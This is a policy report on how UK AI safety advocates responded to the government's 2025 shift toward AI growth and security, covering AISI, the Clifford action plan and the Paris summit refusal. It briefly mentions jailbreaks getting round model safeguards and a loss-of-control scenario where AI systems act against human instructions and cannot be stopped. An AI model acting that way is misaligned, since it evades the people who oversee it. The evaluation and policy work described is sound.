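# How UK AI Safety Advocates Responded to the Government's 2025 Turn to Growth and Security

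## UK policy on AI safety before 2025 and the groups that tried to shape it

Preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) became a priority for the UK government in 2023, when the country hosted the first global summit on AI safety and set up the first state body for testing advanced AI. In early 2025 the government adopted a plan to grow the economy through AI, declined to sign an international statement in Paris and removed the word "safety" from the name of its testing body. Charities, think tanks and campaign groups that had been asking ministers for tighter control of AI now faced a government more interested in growth and national security.

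### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories listed bias, privacy and deceptive content among the existing problems that needed attention. They kept their strongest language for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which they thought could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure of human control. The declaration created no legal duties. Governments undertook to build shared evidence and develop their own policies, and accepted that those policies would differ.

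Matt Clifford, who later wrote the growth plan of January 2025, was Sunak's representative for the summit. He appeared before MPs in that role a week after the summit, according to the hearing transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened on the summit's second day. It was a new name for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government had announced in April 2023 and given an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to fund it at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, as long as it still needed that much, and gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

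Most of the work consisted of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how easily someone can make it misbehave. The founding paper set out four areas for them:

- whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, make biological or chemical weapons or run disinformation campaigns;
- effects on society, including discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack;
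- loss of control, where AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot reliably stop them.

So the original remit covered everyday harms as well as catastrophic risk, the risk of death or disruption on a very large scale. It also included both AI safety and AI security. The government defined "AI safety" broadly, as preventing and reducing harms of any kind from AI, and "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers. These definitions became important when the name changed.

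The institute grew quickly. Early in 2024 AISI reported 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, it had more than 30, was planning an office in San Francisco and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. In April it had tested publicly available language models and found that even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) worked. Other countries set up their own institutes. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), the technology secretary told the Commons on 20 November 2024 that an international network of these institutes was meeting for the first time that day.

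### Testing without legal powers

Sunak said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Yet AISI, the institute he created, could test models before release only if companies agreed, because no law obliged them to give it access. This arrangement was known as voluntary access. According to its founding paper, AISI was "not a regulator", and it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

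The terms were vague from the start. Sunak announced at the summit that governments and companies had agreed to test new models before release, but UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. The agreement was not binding, and nobody published its details. Press reports from the summit named eight companies that would "deepen" the access they already gave the Taskforce. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), a critique published the following spring, listed only four that had committed to access before release: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

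By then there were signs that the promise was not being kept. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed reporting by Politico that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release and that only Google DeepMind had done so. AISI gave a more positive account in May 2024, describing "real engagement" from the leading companies and mentioning that it had tested one frontier model before deployment. The two accounts are compatible, since both would be true if one company had shared one model. Access probably improved over the year. In November, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the 16 included an OpenAI model, and that officials expected legislation to make it easier to work with more companies. But the total does not show how many of the models the institute had access to before their public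 release.

MPs had asked for that kind of information, including which models AISI had been unable to access and why. The government replied in January 2025 that many of the details were commercially sensitive, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Parliament therefore had little way to check whether voluntary access worked.

After speaking to dozens of people working on evaluations and in safety-critical industries, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the tests could not show whether AI was safe in use, even when AISI had models to test. A developer can train a model on the test questions, or pick tests on which it does well. A small change made after testing can undo a model's safeguards, so the version AISI tests may differ from the one the public uses. A test of a model such as GPT-4 also reveals little about a product built on it, because safety depends on who uses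 the product and where. AISI could usually only send prompts and read the answers, without seeing the training data.

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from this that AISI should work with sector regulators to test products in context, and that Parliament should pass a law giving AISI and those regulators power to compel access to models and training data and to block unsafe releases. It compared this with the rules for medicines, which a company cannot sell until a regulator approves them. The government had already acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities, but it still valued them as an early warning. The jailbreak results suggest that evaluations did have this value, since fairly simple tests had found a real weakness, but AISI had no power to make a company fix it.

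### Labour's promise of binding regulation

Sunak had said he would not "rush" to regulate. The Labour Party, then in opposition, responded on the day the summit closed. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reported that the party promised to make companies notify the government before training models above a certain level of capability, and to require safety tests with independent oversight.

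Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election gave less detail. To keep AI safe, it promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", meaning legal duties that a public authority can enforce. Labour was already presenting regulation alongside growth well before January 2025. The promise appears in the manifesto's chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, in the same paragraph as a pledge to create an office that would help regulators approve new technologies faster, and just after it.

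After Labour won the election, Peter Kyle became technology secretary. The newsletter Transformer noted the day after the vote that he had already said Labour would put AISI on a statutory footing and require frontier developers to release their safety data. The King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the new government's legislative programme, was more cautious. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The speech contained more than 35 bills, but Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific law on AI.

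In November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate in 2025 to make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and AISI independent of his department, Tech Monitor reported. He explained the plan more fully to MPs on 3 December, in the transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He argued that nobody could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code. He also tried to reassure the industry that he was "merely putting it on to a statutory footing" and would not change the code's content. A later correction explained that by the code he meant the commitments companies had made at the AI safety summits. He said AISI would become an arm's-length body so that no minister, including him, could play political games with it.

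This was much less than Labour had offered in November 2023. Kyle left out the duty to notify government before training a large model, and he mentioned no power to block a release, which the Ada Lovelace Institute considered essential. Labour had narrowed its promise before the government turned to growth and security. The promise was still official policy at the end of 2024, but ministers had published neither a bill nor a consultation.

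The government kept repeating its promise into the new year. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), which Parliament dates to 10 January, it told MPs that AI needed its own legislation and that a consultation would follow "shortly". According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the new legal footing was meant to strengthen AISI's role in *voluntary* collaboration with developers, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's talk of making the agreements binding. Debbie Heywood of the law firm Taylor Wessing noted soon afterwards that the consultation had apparently slipped to the spring. On 3 February, Kyle (2025) still said in *The Government response to the Call for Views* that the government would deliver the manifesto commitment. Advocates who pressed for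 a law that winter were asking ministers to carry out their own stated plan.

### The advocates

The organisations that wanted more from the government differed in what they feared, and this shaped how they worked.

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute to study how AI and data affect people and society. The institute's staff use "AI safety" to mean protection from all kinds of harm, from a single faulty system to damage across society. In 2023 the government named the institute among the organisations whose work AISI's tests of social effects would build on. The institute still published its critique six months later. Full Fact and the AI Now Institute share its concern with everyday harms. Full Fact is a British fact-checking charity that also campaigns for better rules on online misinformation. AI Now, based in New York, researches the power of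 the large technology companies and often comments on British policy.

Two think tanks focus mainly on catastrophic risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) advises governments directly, with the stated mission of transforming "global resilience to extreme risks". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University, researches how states and companies should manage advanced AI. Both depend on officials being willing to listen, rather than on protest.

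In August 2023, before the summit, CLTR and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). The paper advised ministers to develop checks on frontier systems before and after release, to keep autonomous AI out of functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent, and to explore licensing and legal liability for developers. It also expressed regret at the gulf between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones, and set out a framework intended to serve both, so the division by type of harm is only a rough guide.

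The campaigners want to stop some AI development. ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence because it believes such systems could cause human extinction. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. ControlAI began systematically briefing British lawmakers in November 2024 and says it has since briefed more than 150 of them, as well as the prime minister's office. PauseAI UK, the British arm of an international volunteer movement, wants developers to stop training the most powerful models until someone can show that doing so is safe. Its members protest and write to their MPs.

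### Adaptation and opposition

An advocacy organisation adapts to a government's new priorities when it changes its wording, demands or audience to suit them. It opposes those priorities when it publicly rejects them or demands something the government has declined to do. It can do both at once.

Suppose an invented charity has campaigned since 2023, under the slogan "Prevent AI catastrophe", for a law requiring developers to obtain a licence before training their largest models. In March 2025 it renames the campaign "Secure AI for a growing Britain" and starts sending its briefings to the Treasury as well as the technology department. The briefings still call for the licence on the first page. The charity has changed its wording and its audience, but if ministers have refused to introduce licensing, it still opposes government policy. If it had kept the old slogan and asked for a voluntary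 code instead, it would have sounded as defiant as before but dropped its demand for a licensing law.

Some of what looks like adaptation in 2025 began earlier. A 2023 paper that CLTR co-wrote, with support from the Turing Institute's defence and security programme, warned that public fear of AI could slow adoption and deprive the country of its benefits. Talk of security and adoption from CLTR after January 2025 is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of a change. ControlAI began lobbying Parliament two months before the growth plan appeared.

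The decisions that set the "before" and "after" came within five weeks:

- **13 January 2025:** the government published Clifford's 50 recommendations for growing and adopting AI with its reply, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).
- **11 February 2025:** the UK and the United States declined to sign the leaders' statement at the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **14 February 2025:** Kyle (2025) announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

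## The AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025

Peter Kyle commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan in July 2024, his first month as technology secretary. He gave the job to Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of ambitious research. The government published the plan as an independent report on 13 January 2025. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, told the press at University College London that day that he wanted to "mainline AI into the veins" of the country, according to Global Government Forum's *‘Global race of our lives’* (2025).

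Kyle explained the change of emphasis to MPs in a written statement, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025). He wrote that Britain had "led the world on AI safety" and now had a responsibility to lead in seizing AI's opportunities. He listed four actions: special zones for data centres, more public computing power, a council on AI's energy needs and a team to support British AI companies. None concerned safety, and he did not mention the law on frontier AI that he had described to a committee of MPs six weeks earlier.

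### Computing power, public services and national champions

Clifford thought AI would probably keep improving quickly, and argued that the UK should prepare for this despite the uncertainty. If progress slowed, the country would still benefit from existing systems and from the computers and skills it had paid for. If progress continued, a country without a stake in the technology would have to leave the important decisions to others. He called this a "crucial asymmetric bet". The downside he considered was spending money on a technology that stalled, not harm from systems adopted too quickly.

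He began with "compute", the processing power needed to train and run AI models. He wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected each pound spent on chips to buy eight times as much computing by then, so on his figures spending on chips would have to rise only about two and a half times. But he also assumed computing needs would grow fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold over five years, so even a twentyfold expansion would leave public researchers further behind the largest companies.

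Private investors would have to pay for most of the country's data centres. To attract them, Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, where developers would get planning approval and electricity faster. The government chose Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for the first zone. The data centre there would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500.

Nineteen of the 50 recommendations were about adoption, mostly in public services. Departments would look for problems that AI might solve, run small trials, publish the results and extend the successful ones across the country, a method Clifford called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". His examples included lesson planning and reading chest X-rays. He also cited an estimate, from a study of Google's impact in the UK, that adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

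The final recommendation was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in AI companies, form joint ventures with them and offer them computing power, public data and help recruiting from abroad. In return, the state would get a share of the gains and some influence over how companies govern frontier AI. Clifford saw this as relevant to safety because he expected the countries that build the most advanced systems to decide how cautious those systems are. But a stake in one company gives ministers no influence over its competitors. The technology department would also invest in frontier companies while running the institute that tests their models, a conflict of interest that Clifford did not discuss.

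### What the plan contained on safety

Clifford considered the UK's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation an advantage and advised ministers to preserve it. Under this approach, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, existing laws such as those on data protection, product safety and equality apply to AI, and each regulator takes account of five common principles, including fairness and transparency, in its own sector. No single law governs AI as a whole. Clifford accepted that the government had to protect people from the most significant risks and build public trust, as long as it did not block the technology's benefits.

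The AI Opportunities Action Plan strongly supported AISI. It recommended that the institute keep growing and expand its research on model testing, the basic science of AI safety and society's ability to cope with AI. It credited AISI with being the first institute of its kind to test frontier models before release, and said this gave the UK influence abroad. The same recommendation called it "essential to act quickly" to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models, so the plan was not arguing against regulation.

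He did add the condition that any regulation should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. He probably meant the trust of AI companies, since AISI depended on them for access to models. That condition would favour a light law like the one Kyle had described over the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for powers to block unsafe releases.

Clifford proposed more money for sector regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, and more pressure on them to promote growth. The money would pay for AI expertise, some of which he thought they needed urgently. Many regulators already have a legal duty to consider economic growth, known as the Growth Duty. Clifford wanted departments to include safe AI innovation in their guidance to regulators, and every regulator to publish a yearly account of how it had enabled growth through AI. He suggested measuring how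 long regulators took to issue guidance and decide on licences, and how much they spent on AI work, though these measures would not show whether AI had harmed anyone.

If this failed to speed regulators up, he thought ministers should consider the more radical option of a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products, override the rules of individual sectors and accept liability for the risks.

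Clifford also recommended investment in assurance, independent checking that an AI system works as its maker claims. The government would fund new tools for this and expand AISI's grants for research on wider risks to society. He separately suggested that public contracts set quality standards and require suppliers to evaluate performance, but he proposed no general duty on companies to have their products checked.

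Clifford did not recommend a system for collecting reports of AI incidents, although a government that tests AI across its public services would have good reason to record what goes wrong. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the think tank CLTR had earlier proposed that the technology department begin collecting such reports, starting with the most urgent gap and perhaps later gathering them from all regulators.

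### The government's reply

The UK government agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations. It partly agreed to two others, one on a collection of British media for training AI and one on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. It responded to the recommendation on copyright by saying that it had already launched a consultation.

Even when ministers agreed with Clifford, they sometimes committed to less than he had asked for. He wanted them to "require" annual reports from all regulators, but they agreed only to "request" reports from regulators with significant AI activities. They promised to assess each regulator's funding needs before the 2025 Spending Review, which would set departmental budgets. They would only "seek to prioritise" extra funding for AISI's grants. They did not comment on the idea of a central body that could override other regulators.

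Ministers went further than Clifford on legislation. He had asked for clarity, and they promised to consult on a law and said they intended to make AISI a statutory body, established by an Act of Parliament. The delivery date was spring 2025. They said the law would give companies "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and protect the public from critical risks posed by the next generation of the most powerful models. This was Labour's manifesto promise reworded to fit a growth plan, and it did not cover everyday harms.

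The promise was also easy to miss. Ministers put it in a table near the end of the reply, in the row for the recommendation on AISI. Starmer did not mention it in his foreword, and the main text contained only a general commitment to set out an approach to AI regulation.

### How organisations responded

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave one of the fullest responses from a group concerned with AI's harms. Her statement appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a collection of comments mostly from scientists and engineers. Marcus welcomed the aim of shared prosperity, the plan to use public purchasing to influence how companies develop AI, and the promise of more resources for regulators. She thought a loss of public confidence would be the greatest obstacle to AI's benefits.

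Marcus said the government should be cautious about formally requiring watchdogs to pursue growth, because people might lose trust in a regulator that did not seem to be protecting them. She said ministers should remember the past backlash against sharing medical data before opening up more of it. Marcus asked how departments would run trials quickly and safely, and how they would tell each other about failures as well as successes. She also urged the government to look beyond "a narrow subset of extreme risks" and produce a credible plan for dealing with broader harms.

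The law ministers had just promised would not have met that last demand, because it was to cover only the most powerful models. Marcus had adapted her argument to a government interested in adoption by presenting protection as a condition of success, but she was still asking for something ministers had not offered. She did not repeat the institute's 2024 call for a power to block releases, though little should be read into that, since she was writing a short press comment on a plan about growth.

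Other contributors to the collection were more favourable but had similar concerns. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, was pleased that Clifford treated safety and proportionate regulation as strengths. He also wanted firm technical standards for frontier AI. Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute, welcomed the investment but warned that generative AI makes things up and can fail unpredictably. He said humans should therefore stay closely involved in any use that affects safety. Shweta Singh of the University of Warwick pointed to facial recognition systems that misidentify people of colour more often than others and have led to wrongful arrests.

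The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that works on data policy, pointed out in *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* that Clifford had not mentioned the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was then going through Parliament. The institute considered the bill essential to much of the plan. It also asked for a ten-year programme of data infrastructure, including technologies that protect privacy.

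No response to the plan from CLTR or ControlAI has been found, although either may have commented somewhere that is hard to find. Both groups worry mainly about catastrophic risk, and they may have had less to object to than the Ada Lovelace Institute did because the plan and reply together offered more money for AISI and a consultation on frontier AI.

According to Which?'s *The AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the consumer group took part in consultations with civil society in August 2024, before Clifford finished the plan, and submitted a short statement on how firms and consumers were adopting AI. It saw "immense potential" in the technology.

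Charities responded later, on 6 May, when the Charity AI Task Force, a coalition of charities, funders, regulators and companies, sent the government its *Response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The coalition asked to be included in carrying out the plan, and requested a meeting with Kyle, regular contact with the officials tracking progress and the same support as a similar task force for small businesses. It cited early survey findings that 76% of charities were using AI, up from 35% in 2023. It also offered charities as an early warning system, because they work with vulnerable people and would see harms as they arose. It asked for no new rules and praised the "accelerated pace" that ministers had chosen. The task force had no earlier demands to give up, because it was a new body formed to work with the government on AI.

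### Does safety lead to trust, and trust to growth?

Ministers, Clifford and Marcus all believed that people are slow to use technology they distrust. Later polling supports this. In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, a survey by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos, 38% of respondents named lack of trust as a barrier to adoption. More adults saw AI as a risk to the economy (39%) than as an opportunity (20%). The institute, which wants faster adoption, concluded that the government would struggle to carry out the plan without broader public support. The dispute was over what would make people trust AI more, which these figures do not show.

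As evidence that regulation can help growth, Clifford cited the expansion of the British cyber security industry and credited "sandboxes", in which regulators let companies try out products under supervision, with helping financial technology start-ups. He also argued that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest. These arguments are plausible, but they concern the confidence of companies, and a start-up benefits from a quick and predictable licence even if its customers have never heard of the regulator.

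People need some reason to believe that someone will prevent or correct mistakes, and the plan gave them few new ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute had pointed out in 2024 that AISI's tests revealed little about the products people use. Assurance would be largely optional. Sector regulators could enforce existing law, but Clifford wanted them to report on how much innovation they had enabled. The critics were right that ministers were counting on public trust without adding rules to justify it, and the promised law on frontier models would have only partly solved this problem.

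The government could reasonably have answered that people already had rights under data protection, equality and consumer law, and that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from people who need them. Clifford gave the example of medicine, where delay can also harm patients. That risk is a reason to design rules carefully, but it does not show that people trust AI under the existing ones.

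Rising adoption would not be evidence of rising trust either. In its progress report a year later, the UK government said that AI was helping to read a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Patients do not usually choose the software a hospital uses, so the state can increase adoption this way without any increase in trust. Distrust would be more likely to show where people have a choice, such as whether to share their health records.

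### What ministers had delivered by January 2026

Ministers published the progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, on 29 January 2026. They counted 38 of the 50 commitments as met and put the details of each one on a public dashboard. By then they had named five Growth Zones, opened a supercomputer in Bristol and set aside up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit. The table compares Clifford's main recommendations on safety and regulation with what ministers reported.

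| Clifford's recommendation | What ministers reported a year later |
|---|---|
| Support and expand AISI | £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review; more than 100 researchers |
| Clarify how the government will regulate frontier models | Nothing on the promised law or on making AISI a statutory body |
| Fund AI expertise at regulators | Two funds, of £3.6 million and £8.9 million |
| Make regulators report each year on innovation | Guidance issued; regulators still to publish plans and begin reporting |
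| Invest in assurance | A roadmap, a new measurement centre and an £11 million fund due to open in spring 2026 |

AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, did well in a year when ministers were concentrating on growth. The government followed Clifford's advice on testing capacity, at least. AISI's technical staff had roughly tripled since May 2024, and it had tested 30 models, nearly double its total in November 2024. It had also published a study in *Science* on how AI persuades people, and was running an international research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

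The other safety recommendations received much less funding. The two funds for regulators totalled £12.5 million, a fortieth of the amount available to invest in British AI companies. The assurance fund had not yet opened for applications, and ministers were already considering using part of it to support AI adoption.

The government had meanwhile taken an early step towards Clifford's most radical suggestion by calling for evidence on an AI Growth Lab, a sandbox covering the whole economy that would relax rules for AI products that "current regulation hinders". The lab resembles the central body he had suggested, although it would supervise the products it let through. Ministers reported no progress on the consultation about frontier models that they had promised for spring 2025.

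Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, still argued from trust, writing in her foreword that Britain would succeed only if people were confident that AI was safe and were supported through the changes it brought. She then described a unit to study AI's effects on work and a programme to train 10 million people in AI skills. These measures may reassure people who fear for their jobs, but they do not make AI systems safer.

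The missing law attracted little notice in the legal press. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote in its *AI report card update* (2026) that stronger AI legislation had not been among the previous year's commitments. That is true of Clifford's numbered list but overlooks the government's reply, in which ministers had promised the consultation and set a date for it. The firm suspected a "Washington effect", in which the United States had signalled that it was wary of new AI laws and other governments had lowered their ambitions. Ministers gave no explanation in the progress report.

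## The refusal to sign the Paris summit statement, February 2025

Four weeks after adopting the growth plan, the government sent Peter Kyle to Paris for the AI Action Summit, which France and India hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third summit in the series, after Bletchley and then Seoul in May 2024, and the first not to concentrate on safety. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract investors to France. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, he announced more than €109 billion of investment and brought together over 1,000 participants, ten times the limit the UK had set for Bletchley.

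In January, a Treasury minister wrote in HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance* that the UK was "set to play a key role" in Paris. Instead, the UK drew attention mainly for joining the United States in not signing the leaders' statement.

### What the signatories agreed

Fifty-eight countries, including China, India and Japan, signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. In the text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, they affirmed six priorities:

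- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that it is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- encouraging innovation while avoiding concentrated markets;
- using AI in ways that are good for work and growth;
- making it sustainable "for people and the planet";
- cooperating on international governance.

Most of the rest of the statement described work already under way or a need for more discussion. Some countries had launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory that would work with the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also repeated an earlier commitment to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. They set no deadlines and placed no duties on AI companies.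 In *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies (2025) that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

Safety took up one short paragraph of the statement. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see, and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, which the Bletchley signatories had taken seriously.

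In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the point at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the Paris statement the week before the summit, pointed out that the draft left out these thresholds. Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for Macron, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

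### The government's reasons

A government spokesperson said the UK "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Both objections are fair descriptions of the text, which does not mention national security and leaves governance mostly to future talks.

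The government also gave slightly different explanations that day. A Downing Street spokesman said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). The minister responsible for AI said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025). The two official objections were about things the statement left out. These later remarks suggest that ministers also disliked something it contained, but they did not say what.

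Many observers suspected that the UK was following the United States. American officials reportedly disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A Downing Street spokesman said "This isn't about the US", and the communities minister, Alex Norris, repeated the denial the next morning, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025).

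The prime minister's spokesperson went further and said officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position". This is hard to take literally, because City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that the American objections were already public on the Monday, when Kyle told Politico that the UK was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force".

The UK did sign other agreements in Paris, which the government described only as covering sustainability and cybersecurity. The first was almost certainly the coalition described in the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), a group of 91 companies, countries and other bodies that want to reduce AI's environmental impact. Digital Policy Alert's *France, UNEP and ITU announced coalition for environmentally sustainable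 artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the UK among the countries involved, but not the United States. The cybersecurity agreement was probably ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis from the French cybersecurity agency that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed. Joining the sustainability coalition suggests that ministers were not simply avoiding anything Washington disliked, though the coalition attracted much less attention than the leaders' statement.

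Members of the House of Lords tried for months to get a fuller answer. The day after the summit, one asked whether the government would suggest amendments. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied on 26 February, restating the two objections but suggesting no amendments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 29 April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance did not name any, but offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

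In July the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, why the UK had refused to sign. Twycross (2025) replied on 24 July with the same two reasons, in almost the same words as the press statement five months earlier. She mentioned the agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity and said the government was still "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". She added that the legislation would have to fit within "a broader global approach to AI security" and keep the burden on business low. She did not explain what the Paris statement should have contained.

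### Who criticised the statement and who criticised the refusal

Some of the harshest comments about the Paris summit were about the statement's text and came before the UK refused to sign. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI called the leaked draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and complained that it ignored the global security risks of superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called its omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign.

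The Ada Lovelace Institute also criticised the declaration early, calling it "not strong enough" on 10 February, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported that Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, said the text failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and contained no tools for holding companies responsible for harm. She saw more promise in other results of the summit, including the sustainability coalition and a new foundation for public-interest AI, provided the foundation had enough money and stayed independent.

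After the UK's decision became known, Russell told Carroll (2025), in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, that the summit's only plan for safety was an open and inclusive process, "which is completely meaningless". He said people worried about AI safety were "pretty disappointed". Although the article was about Britain's refusal, Russell was criticising the summit statement, which the UK had also rejected.

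Full Fact did criticise the refusal. Andrew Dudfield, the charity's head of AI, said that by not signing, the government "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), he also asked for stronger action on AI-generated misinformation, and said ministers should not leave technology companies to decide how to define and label it. The statement had a little more in it for Full Fact than for Miotti, because information integrity was the only risk the signatories had specifically promised to keep addressing. Dudfield did not mention that promise, but it may help explain why his charity objected more to the refusal than to the weakness of the text.

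Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI, wondered whether ministers objected to a particular passage or were "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Birtwistle's remark is consistent with the criticism from his director, Marcus, who complained about what the statement lacked, while Birtwistle found little in it that a British minister would need to reject.

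Adam Leon Smith of BCS took no clear position on the refusal to sign. He cited a survey in which 88% of technology experts thought it important for the UK to lead on global ethical standards, and said countries would have to show they could work together "whether that's through a declaration or not".

UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision, though not necessarily for the government's reasons. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need for energy, and hoped the refusal would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. The government, however, had joined a coalition on AI's environmental costs on the day of the refusal, and denied that the United States had anything to do with its decision.

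People concerned with everyday harms disagreed about the statement itself. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute thought it did not deal adequately with the "real-world risks and harms" that researchers could already see. But three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing in *Expert Comment*, welcomed its move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and work. Russell had called the omission of those threats negligent.

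### Did refusing to sign mean abandoning safety?

In April, Lord Clement-Jones, another Liberal Democrat, asked Vallance whether the UK, having hosted Bletchley and supported the Seoul agreement, was "now going backwards". Vallance said it was "most certainly not" and pointed to AISI's work. Tasioulas and colleagues believed the refusal came from a wish to align with the United States and an existing preference for less cautious regulation than the EU's.

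The refusal is poor evidence that the government was abandoning safety. The statement did not oblige signatories to test frontier models or restrict dangerous ones, so the UK avoided no such duty by refusing, and a government with no interest in AI safety could have signed without changing its plans. The UK had already accepted the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul, which the Paris statement only praised or noted.

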